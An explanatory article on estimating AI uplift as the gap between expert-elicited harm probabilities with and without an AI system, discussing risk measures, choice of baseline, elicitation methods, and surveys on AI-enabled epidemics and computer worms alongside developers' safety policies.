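# Estimating AI Uplift as the Difference Between Two Elicited Harm Probabilities

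## What does it mean to estimate AI uplift from two probabilities?

AI uplift is how much access to an AI system increases the probability or amount of harm. One way to estimate it is to ask experts for two forecasts of the same harm, one without the AI and one with it, and treat the difference as the risk the AI adds. Researchers have applied this approach in particular to biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is that an AI system could help people do damage they could not do alone.

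A typical pair of probabilities comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That figure rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

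### The two probabilities and the gap between them

The baseline probability, p0, is the probability of the harm over a stated period in a specified world without the AI. The with-AI probability, p1, is the probability of the same harm over the same period when the specified AI is available. In the epidemic example p0 is 0.003 and p1 is 0.015. (Strictly, the 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 with no assumption about the AI capability either way. Which world ought to stand behind p0 is a question of its own.)

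There are several ways to compare the two numbers, and they do not give the same answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | about 5.06 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the epidemic, the odds are about 0.00301 without the capability and 0.01523 with it. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio here because both probabilities are so small that dividing by 1 − p barely changes them. The two ratios differ more when events are common. If a harm's probability rose from 10% to 50% (invented numbers), the risk ratio would still be 5, but the odds ratio would be 9.

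A claim that an AI system "increases risk fivefold" therefore means little unless p0 is known. Five times one in a billion is still a very small risk. A hypothetical rise from 30% to 31.2% has the same risk difference as the epidemic example, but a risk ratio of only 1.04.

Of the measures, the risk difference converts most directly to expected harm. Taken at face value, a 1.2-percentage-point increase in the annual probability of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The severity of the event matters as much as the size of the increase. The web abstract of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, for an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf terrorist under one scenario of AI assistance. It equates that increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly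 two million deaths per epidemic.

### Why anyone asks for two numbers

For a frequent harm, an analyst could count cases before and after an AI system's release. Large human-caused epidemics are too rare for that, and some of the attacks that worry researchers have never happened. Cybercrime is common, but little data links the actual damage to AI use. Nuclear accidents are also rare, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgment to help estimate the risks of power plants.

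AI developers have a great deal of data on what their models can do, much of it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. A model's score doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets defend themselves, or whether the exercises resemble the work that holds real attackers back. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this distance between test results and real-world consequences the "inference gap". Estimating the consequences from the test results requires someone's judgment, and asking for a probability at least makes that judgment explicit enough for others to dispute.

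p1 alone is not enough because it includes risk from people who would attempt an attack even without the model. A company's decision about a model therefore depends on marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reviews AI companies' policies and reports that they increasingly assess their models this way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It defines the uplift of an AI assistant as a difference in risk, in units of expected damage.

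Many expert surveys on AI elicit probabilities that can't be used to estimate uplift. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the probability of catastrophic harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios, one where current trends continue and one with pragmatic mitigations. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the probability at 10% or more if current trends continue. Both scenarios assume a world with AI, so uplift can't be calculated from them. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the experts think mitigation would reduce the probability of harm.

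### How experts arrive at a number

Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting numerical judgments from people with relevant knowledge. Unlike in an ordinary consultation, the organizers fix the procedure in advance, and the result is a number with its uncertainty, often a full probability distribution.

Estimating uplift requires a question that specifies the harm, the period, the people involved and the AI system they can use. "Will AI make epidemics more likely?" is too vague to answer with a number. Writing a sufficiently specific question is hard. In their cybersecurity pilot, Murray and colleagues asked how likely a criminal group was to create malware with the help of a language model of a given ability. Participants wanted to know what level of defense to assume, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the test task every time or only once. Two of the experts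 misread the question, and the researchers dropped their answers.

Each expert then answers alone. Organizers commonly ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. For example, an expert might say, "1%, somewhere from 0.1% to 4%, and I am 80% sure of that range." Next, the experts see one another's answers, discuss their reasons, and give revised estimates. The discussion can change estimates substantially. One participant in the malware pilot began at 75% on the easiest task and ended at 30%. The organizers then combine the revised estimates into one figure, usually a mean or a median.

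The best-known procedure of this type is the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. In its classic form, experts answer in several rounds until their views converge. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers but have no other contact. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant that adds open discussion, does not require agreement, and combines the final private estimates mathematically.

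The formality is justified because, as Hemming and Burgman (2018) point out in *Who to Trust?*, years of experience and the esteem of colleagues do not predict who will be accurate on uncertain questions. A diverse group usually does better than its median member. *Who to Trust?* also reports that the steps of IDEA made experts' best guesses more accurate and their ranges more reliable in tests on questions from the experts' own fields.

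Those tests depended on questions whose answers became known. The epidemic forecasts are much harder to check. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 97%. At 1.5%, it would be about 86%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone tell the two risks apart.

### Who supplies which number

Studies differ in where p0 and p1 come from, and this affects whether the two numbers are likely to be wrong in the same way.

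In the epidemic survey, the same people gave both probabilities, so each respondent brought the same beliefs to both answers. Someone who overestimates how many people want to start an epidemic will probably set both p0 and p1 too high, and subtracting p0 from p1 removes part of that error. A mistake about the AI itself, such as reading too much into a virology test, affects only p1, so all of that error remains in the difference.

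Another design takes p0 from historical data and asks experts only for p1. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, does this for cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set baseline values from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, then had a specialist review them. To check the review, they planted three false values among the twelve probabilities one reviewer assessed. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the check covered only one person and deliberately planted errors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the with-AI values for one of the scenarios, and the researchers also tried using language models as experts.

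The estimates of p0 and p1 can be wrong for unrelated reasons. Incident reports miss attacks that victims don't disclose, which makes the estimate of p0 too low. Experts may overestimate p1 because they were impressed by a benchmark result. The two errors won't necessarily be in the same direction, and when they are in opposite directions, the error in the difference p1 − p0 is the sum of their sizes.

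Separate groups of people can also supply p0 and p1. In the malware pilot, p0 came from an earlier study, in which professional forecasters put the criminals' chance of success without a language model at 25%. The cybersecurity experts estimated only p1, the chance with a language model, and put it at 30–35% for the models of the time. The uplift was therefore 5 to 10 percentage points on a single step of an attack.

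Different people estimated the two probabilities, but their errors may not be independent, because the organizers told the experts about the forecasters' 25% baseline. People who start from a given number tend to adjust too little away from it, a bias that *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) lists as anchoring. On the easiest task in the pilot, all seven final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have believed that such a weak model would add almost nothing, but they probably wouldn't have answered 28% if the forecasters had said 40%. An error in the baseline can therefore carry over into p1, whoever supplies the baseline.

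Hiding the baseline from the second group would break that link, but the two groups might then imagine different attackers and defenses. p1 could even come out below p0 for reasons unrelated to AI.

### When the errors are larger than the gap

The basic problem with all these designs is that each estimate may be off by more than the true difference between the two probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the true probabilities in the epidemic case were 1.0% without the capability and 1.1% with it. The experts' 0.3% would be too low by 0.7 percentage points, and their 1.5% would be too high by 0.4. Errors of that size would not be surprising for an event whose frequency nobody can count. Yet the estimated uplift would be 1.2 points, twelve times the real uplift of 0.1.

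Errors of that size are plausible. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey that asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Even before they consider what AI might add, people at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 200, or almost one percentage point, so they cannot both be right.

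Participants who agree on p0 can still disagree about uplift. In the malware pilot, everyone used the same p0 of 25% and had the same information about the model. On the second-easiest task, one discussion group finished with answers between 35% and 45%, an uplift of 10 to 20 points. The other finished with answers of 27% or 28%, an uplift of 2 to 3 points. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. The second thought that tidy puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware.

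The survey by Parry and colleagues also offers a rare chance to compare a pair of forecasts with an outcome. Its respondents predicted the result of an uplift trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt three core laboratory tasks with or without AI over eight weeks. The median forecast was that 12% would complete all three tasks with only the internet and 27% with language models as well, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the group with language models scored 1.4 points lower. That difference was not statistically significant, so a modest benefit from the models remains possible. The trial also measured success at laboratory work with models from mid-2025, not the probability of an epidemic. Still, both forecasts were too high, by 5.4 and 21.8 points, and subtracting one from the other left an error of 16.4 points in the estimated uplift.

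## Which world without the AI is the baseline?

Experts can estimate p0 only if they know which AI to remove from the world and what to leave in it. "Without the AI" has at least three meanings, and even experts who agree on p1 will report very different uplifts if they interpret it differently.

In a no-AI baseline, attackers have textbooks, search engines and ordinary software, but no AI that helps them. Murray and colleagues use this baseline in their cyber models. They define marginal risk as the risk AI adds when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of it. In a current-AI baseline, attackers keep today's AI systems but get no newer ones. In a withheld-model baseline, one developer withholds one model while other developers continue as before. Attackers can still use rivals' models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including those released during the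 forecast period.

Suppose the annual probability of a large human-caused epidemic is 1.5% once the new model and its rivals are available. The three baselines in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Baseline | p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 |
| Today's AI only | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 |
| New model withheld, others remain | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.07 |

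All three differences are correct. AI as a whole adds 1.2 points. Existing systems account for 0.7 of that, other developers' new models for 0.4, and the new model for 0.1. The developer can prevent only the last 0.1 by withholding its model, so the withheld-model baseline is usually the most relevant for a decision about a single release.

A baseline that includes other AI models often gives the smallest gap, because an attacker who can't get the new model will use the next best one. The gap can still be large if the new model is well ahead of the others or has much weaker safeguards. But when the gap is only 0.1 points, small errors in the elicited probabilities p0 and p1 can exceed it.

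### Baselines in policies and frameworks

Much of the current language about marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an early policy brief recommended comparing the risk of open models with that of closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a procedure. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add risk. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainty.

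The usual baseline is the status quo, which includes web search and closed AI models. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as a world where the developer keeps the model on its own servers instead of publishing it. To use that baseline, an analyst has to check how well the developer's safeguards work, since a closed model whose safeguards fail may be no safer than an open one.

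Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models available in early 2024 to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but once someone had adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill could produce them. Six of the seven earlier studies they reviewed lacked some part of the analysis needed to show that open models increased risk.

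Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar comparison to decide how much testing an open release needs. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. It also recommends testing what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after removing its safeguards. So for an open-weight model, p1 should describe a world that contains the altered versions as well as the original.

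A company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. An open release that adds almost nothing to the probability of harm while a rival's closed model is available could therefore add a good deal after the rival restricts access. A comparison made on release day misses this unless the question covers a long enough period.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) contains two quite different baselines. A model crosses the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model.

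The policy uses another baseline in its rules on going ahead despite high industry-wide risk. There, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This baseline is close to the withheld-model one. Anthropic previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

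OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also takes rivals' actions into account. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." The Decoder reports that overall risk must not increase as a condition. Whether a release meets this condition depends on the baseline. Suppose a rival's release has raised the annual probability of some harm from 1.0% to 1.4%. If OpenAI then releases a model that leaves it at 1.4%, risk has not increased since the rival's release, but it is 0.4 percentage points higher than before that release.

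In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. At the same time, it published a separate document on how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Other companies' thresholds for cyberattacks leave more room for interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects several of them in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Amazon's threshold refers to material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools." If "tools" includes rivals' AI models, a new model has to do more to cross the threshold each time a rival releases a better one. If "tools" excludes them, the baseline is close to a world without AI. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum reproduces it, refers to "additional expected harm" but does not specify a baseline.

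Meta's thresholds don't require a comparison with a world without the AI. One is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. Evaluators can judge whether a model can do that without estimating p0, although best practice will change. But such a threshold doesn't measure how much risk the model adds, because attackers may already have another way to take over the network.

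### Conditional and causal questions

Even with a clear baseline, the gap may not measure the effect of AI. Surveys often ask for the probability of a harm if AI reaches some level of ability, as the epidemic survey did with virology. This conditional question, P(harm | capability), is about what respondents would expect if they learned that AI had reached that level. A causal question, P(harm | do(capability)), is about what would happen if someone added the ability to the world and left everything else as it was.

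They can differ because a world in which AI has reached the level is probably different in other ways. A respondent who learns that AI can match a top team of virologists may infer that specialized tools for designing biological molecules have also improved. The respondent may think governments have responded to years of AI progress by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or may imagine a later date than for p0, with more trained people and cheaper equipment. Each of these assumptions changes p1, even though the question doesn't include them.

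In an invented example, an expert sets p0 at 0.3% and believes that the virology ability alone would add 0.6 percentage points. The expert also infers that better specialized tools would add 0.8 points and that better defenses would remove 0.2. The expert therefore answers the conditional question with 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.5%. The gap is 1.2 points, twice the effect of the ability itself.

Another expert has the same p0 and the same belief about the ability, but thinks mostly about defenses and expects them to remove 0.5 points. This expert answers 0.4%, so the gap is 0.1 points. The two experts disagree only about what else would be true in a world that had the AI, but their gaps differ by a factor of twelve, which makes them seem to disagree about how dangerous the AI is.

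A forecast with no condition attached causes a further problem if it serves as p0. It already includes some chance that AI will reach the level. Let q be that chance, p₊ the probability of harm if AI reaches the level, and p₋ the probability if it does not. The unconditional forecast is then

p = q × p₊ + (1 − q) × p₋

Suppose one expert gives p = 0.3%, p₊ = 1.5% and q = 10%. Solving for p₋ gives about 0.17%. The gap between the worlds with and without the ability is therefore about 1.33 points, while subtracting the unconditional forecast p from p₊ gives 1.2 points. This method understates the gap more as q grows, so the error is larger when experts think the ability is almost certain to arrive.

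Which kind of question is better depends on the purpose. A health ministry that wants to know how much danger to prepare for once AI reaches a certain level should ask the conditional question, since it will face everything in that world, including better tools and defenses. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the causal answer, because its decision changes the model's availability but not the calendar date.

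The instruction to hold "everything else" fixed goes too far, though, if respondents also hold the consequences of the release fixed. Kapoor and colleagues say that an estimate of marginal risk should anticipate how defenses will change in response to the new threat. They point out that AI models can help defenders, for example by extending fuzzing, which feeds software many unusual inputs to expose its flaws. Patches that defenders would make only because they had the new model should count in p1 alone, while patches they would have made anyway by the later date should count in both p0 and p1.

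A question about the AI's causal effect should give the same date and starting defenses for both probabilities, list the other AI tools available in each scenario, and tell respondents to include reactions to the model. This takes more words than "if AI could do X," and respondents may still fill in details of their own. If they write down their assumptions, the organizers can at least see whether two experts imagined different worlds.

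### A baseline that moves

Historical data needs no hypothetical, but it doesn't avoid these problems, because each year of data comes from a particular mixture of AI use, attackers and defenses. Recent incidents include attacks in which criminals used AI, so if AI has helped the attackers, the frequency of recent incidents is too high for a no-AI baseline. Older incidents may involve little or no AI, but they happened when software and security were different. The Frontier Model Forum observes that people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones, and that an advanced technique can become routine defensive practice.

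Suppose 10% of attacks of a certain kind succeeded before language models became useful. Security has since improved, so only 7% would succeed today without AI. With the AI that attackers currently use, 11% succeed, and with a new model 14% would. The true uplift from all AI, including the new model, is 7 percentage points, but using the old success rate as the baseline gives 4 points, and using the current rate gives 3.

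The recent figure of three points is correct for a current-AI baseline, but presenting it as the effect of AI as a whole would be a mistake. The old figure matches no present-day baseline. It is too low here because security improved, and it would be too high if attacks had become easier for reasons unrelated to AI.

Fixing the baseline at a past date, as Anthropic does with the models of 2023, keeps the definition constant, but the probability still has to be estimated because nobody can observe how often attackers with only 2023's AI would succeed against the defenses of 2026. The estimate gets harder as more time passes.

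A comparison over time can also hide a large effect of AI. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 the company considered a case in which progress stayed constant or slowed, but would have been dramatically slower still without AI tools. It decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady trend gives some reason to expect more of the same. That is reasonable for a warning sign, but it would badly underestimate uplift, putting AI's contribution at zero or below when it was large.

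### Many small increases

When each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, total risk can climb without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose a rule lets a developer release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. If twelve successive models each add 0.1 points, all of them pass, and the probability rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound in this way across open-weight releases. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release.

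Simultaneous releases can hide risk even more completely. Suppose two companies release equivalent models. Either model alone would raise the probability of harm from 1.0% to 1.4%, and the second adds nothing once the first is available. Each developer can correctly say that its own model makes no difference if the other is released. Together the two models add 0.4 percentage points, but measured against the withheld-model baseline, each has an uplift of zero.

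That reasoning also depends on the rival behaving the same way whether or not the company releases its model. If the release would push rivals to release sooner, some of their models result from the company's own decision and don't belong in the baseline. In the example at the start of this section, withholding the model might then leave the probability at, say, 1.2% instead of 1.4%, making the gap 0.3 points instead of 0.1. Applying the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition therefore requires evidence about how competitors would respond, and assessing that takes different expertise from virology or cybersecurity.

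Defenders of marginal comparisons can reply that a developer can also track total risk, which is p1, and the experts have already estimated it. Publishing p1 beside the difference would show the climb from 0.3% to 1.5%, and so would measuring every release against a fixed baseline as well as the latest baseline.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Under the current policy, Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that each type of threat still poses after safeguards, and must acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make accumulating risk harder to miss, but they don't set a level of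 total risk at which releases must stop.

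## What happens when experts forecast the whole harm twice?

The most direct way to get p0 and p1 is to ask the same people to forecast the final harm in both worlds, without asking about the steps leading to it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its epidemic survey, published in July 2025. It also helped two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, do the same for computer worms. In both surveys, the median forecast rose severalfold when respondents assumed a more capable AI.

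### The epidemic survey

Besides the 46 experts, the institute recruited 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and a research consortium for engineering biology. Twenty-seven of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest had expertise in one of the two.

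Everyone forecast the risk for 2028 both unconditionally and under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do in the first quarter of 2026. The 1.5% figure is for the case where an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting exam called the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other assumptions raised the experts' median by a similar amount. In its summary, the institute says only that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

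The institute's chart of the results shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might change if the institute surveyed another group of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. In a hypothetical survey with enough respondents, the interval around a median of 1.5% could be narrow even if a quarter of them answered below 0.1% and another quarter above 5%.

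Respondents also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. They first assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. They then assumed that AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also assumed that the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%. The baseline was 0.3%, so the measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The institute reports that the measures also brought the risk close to baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

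The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and 0.4% figures a few lines apart. Subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of the safeguards, because the experts forecast 1.5% assuming a test result and 0.4% assuming that many non-experts can make a virus. The right starting point for calculating that effect is 1.25%.

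The lower forecast, 1.25%, was for an AI that lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. This is odd, because such an AI sounds far more dangerous than one that does well on a troubleshooting test. Respondents may have thought that an AI with the test score would help skilled people as well as novices, or the difference may be due to chance. Or many respondents may have raised their forecasts by about the same amount for any alarming ability, in which case the rise to 1.5% would be weak evidence about virology troubleshooting in particular.

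### When an AI met the condition

Most participants thought no AI would match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare AI models with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

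The comparison with virologists shows only that the condition is true. The 1.5% annual risk of an epidemic is still the experts' opinion about what would follow from that condition. An expert who stands by that opinion should now put the risk at about 1.5%, and one who thinks 1.5% is too high for the present world has to lower the conditional forecast.

Someone might have good reasons to lower it. A respondent who expected the test result in the 2030s may have pictured an AI with many other abilities that o3 lacked. For that person, the early result is partly a sign that the test was easier than it looked. The test also measures what a model can do, but the risk depends on how much of that attackers can get it to do. The respondents thought this mattered a great deal, since they expected safeguards and screening to remove most of the added risk.

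The later survey by Parry and colleagues suggests that other forecasters didn't think meeting the condition was enough to raise the risk to 1.5%. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the survey began after o3 had met the condition and used a slightly broader outcome that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result, so this doesn't prove that the earlier experts would have changed their minds. But it does make it risky to assume the risk is 1.5% because the condition is true, without asking again.

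An AI passed the test much sooner than respondents expected. A policymaker who had planned to introduce DNA screening by 2030, in time for an AI to pass, would have been too late.

### The computer-worm survey

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

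Halstead and Righetti argue that getting such code, which they call an "elite exploit," is the main obstacle for would-be attackers. An elite exploit lets an attacker run commands on a distant computer with an administrator's powers, requires no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. Before 2005, individual hackers often released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Security has improved since then, and states launched the two major attacks of 2017.

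The survey compared two scenarios. In the baseline, AI didn't improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier AI models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed by default that developers would release the models as open weights without safeguards.

The median probability of at least one worm attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high in the second scenario as in the first. The median forecast of total expected damage from such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year.

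The first question counts a $10 billion attack and a $100 billion attack equally, while the second gives the larger attack ten times the weight. A 20% chance of a $10 billion attack and a 2% chance of a $100 billion attack therefore both add $2 billion to expected damage. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of the 2017 worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. If expected damage had risen much faster than the probability, respondents would probably have been expecting larger attacks as well as more of them. Expected damage rose two- to fivefold and the probability threefold, which gives no clear sign of that.

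Halstead and Righetti rule out further AI progress in their baseline, which avoids the error of using an unconditional forecast as p0. That error is probably small in the epidemic survey, because most participants thought the assumed ability was years away.

The worm survey was much smaller, however. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people, and 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied in July and August 2025. Two of the experts answered only a shorter version. A second wave in December and January drew 13 superforecasters and 4 experts but didn't repeat the questions about the whole harm, so the threefold rise rests on at most 21 people. With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one expert who changes their mind can change it a lot.

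Halstead and Righetti acknowledge several other problems. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of those experts had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents couldn't discuss and revise their answers. Most of the forecasts can never be scored, because the assumed study is hypothetical. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the numbers as guides to the order of magnitude.

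Experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk, as they had in the epidemic survey. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the two groups had used separate information, but everyone had read the same 16-page briefing. It is also unsettled whether generalist forecasters can do this kind of work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of researchers in the field, describes forecasters as a possible partial substitute for scarce specialists. It leaves open whether they can usefully estimate how much an AI's abilities would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

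The survey also predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. At the time, AI models were good at finding software vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into working exploits. Halstead and Righetti write that exploit development improved dramatically with Mythos in 2026. The median expert expected AI to meet the survey's condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and both dates now look late.

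Halstead and Righetti didn't think AI had met the condition when they wrote, because Anthropic hadn't publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They couldn't rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability, without safeguards, would meet it. A high benchmark score alone can't show whether the condition has been met, because the condition is about how many real hackers succeed with the model's help. That makes it harder to check than the virology condition, but much closer to the harm.

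### A change in the median is not the typical change

The results of both surveys are easy to misread because they compare the middle answers to two separate questions. The institute writes that "the median expert thinks" the risk is 0.3% and that it rises to 1.5% under the condition. This wording suggests that a typical expert's forecast went up fivefold, but the typical respondent may have changed their forecast by a very different amount.

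Suppose three imaginary experts give the answers in this table. Their medians match those in the epidemic survey.

| | p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 |
| Expert C | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 1.05 |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 2 |

The median p1 is 1.2 percentage points higher than the median p0, and five times as large. But the median individual difference is only 0.1 points, and the median individual ratio is 2. Expert B gave the middle answer to both questions, so the group's medians are B's answers. The other two experts think AI would add very little, and the comparison of medians does not reflect their views about its effect.

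The error can also go the other way. Suppose the three experts had answered 0.1% and 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and 0.6% and 1.0%. The median would be 0.5% for both questions, which suggests that AI adds no risk. Yet two of the three experts think it does, and the median individual difference is 0.3 percentage points.

Parry and colleagues asked 65 people to forecast the probability of a large outbreak before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the median individual change was zero, because 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

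Means don't have this problem when the measure is the risk difference, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences. For the experts in the table, both are about 0.47 points. But one very high answer can dominate a mean, which is a serious drawback when respondents' answers differ by factors of a hundred or more.

The geometric mean works the same way for ratios. With three experts, it is the cube root of the product of their answers. Dividing the geometric mean of p1 by that of p0 gives about 2.2, which is also the geometric mean of the three individual ratios. The geometric mean is less sensitive than the ordinary mean to a single very high answer, but it becomes zero if any expert answers zero.

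The headline results of both surveys are changes in group medians, including the threefold rise in median probability that Halstead and Righetti report. The institute's summary doesn't include individual changes. These figures alone don't show whether most respondents thought AI would multiply the risk by about the same factor, or whether some expected a huge increase and others almost none.

If nearly every expert expects a fivefold increase in the probability of harm, a government can act on that consensus. If half expect no increase and the rest expect a very large one, the government would do better to find out why they disagree before relying on the median. Organizers could show how much the experts agree by publishing each person's pair of answers without names, or at least the median individual difference and ratio.

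### Why ask about the whole harm?

The design is attractive mainly because respondents forecast the outcome people care about. They can consider any route to an epidemic or a worm attack, including routes that an analyst's model leaves out.

Alongside the direct questions, Halstead and Righetti built a risk model that breaks the risk into the abilities of different attackers, their willingness to attack, and the damage an attack would do. To keep this manageable, the model counts only the first major worm attack of the year, and its estimate of the added risk assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. Someone forecasting total damage directly can include copycat attacks and allow for defenders using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities first. If direct forecasts differ systematically from a model's results, experts may disagree with how the model is built.

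Direct questions are also quicker to answer because a respondent gives one number per scenario instead of a dozen. Organizers can therefore survey more people or test more scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirteen AI abilities, which would have been much harder if each one had required a full model.

Having the same person answer both questions also helps, because subtracting one forecast from the other removes part of any error they share. But a person who is told to assume a dangerous new ability may feel that the survey's organizers expect a higher number.

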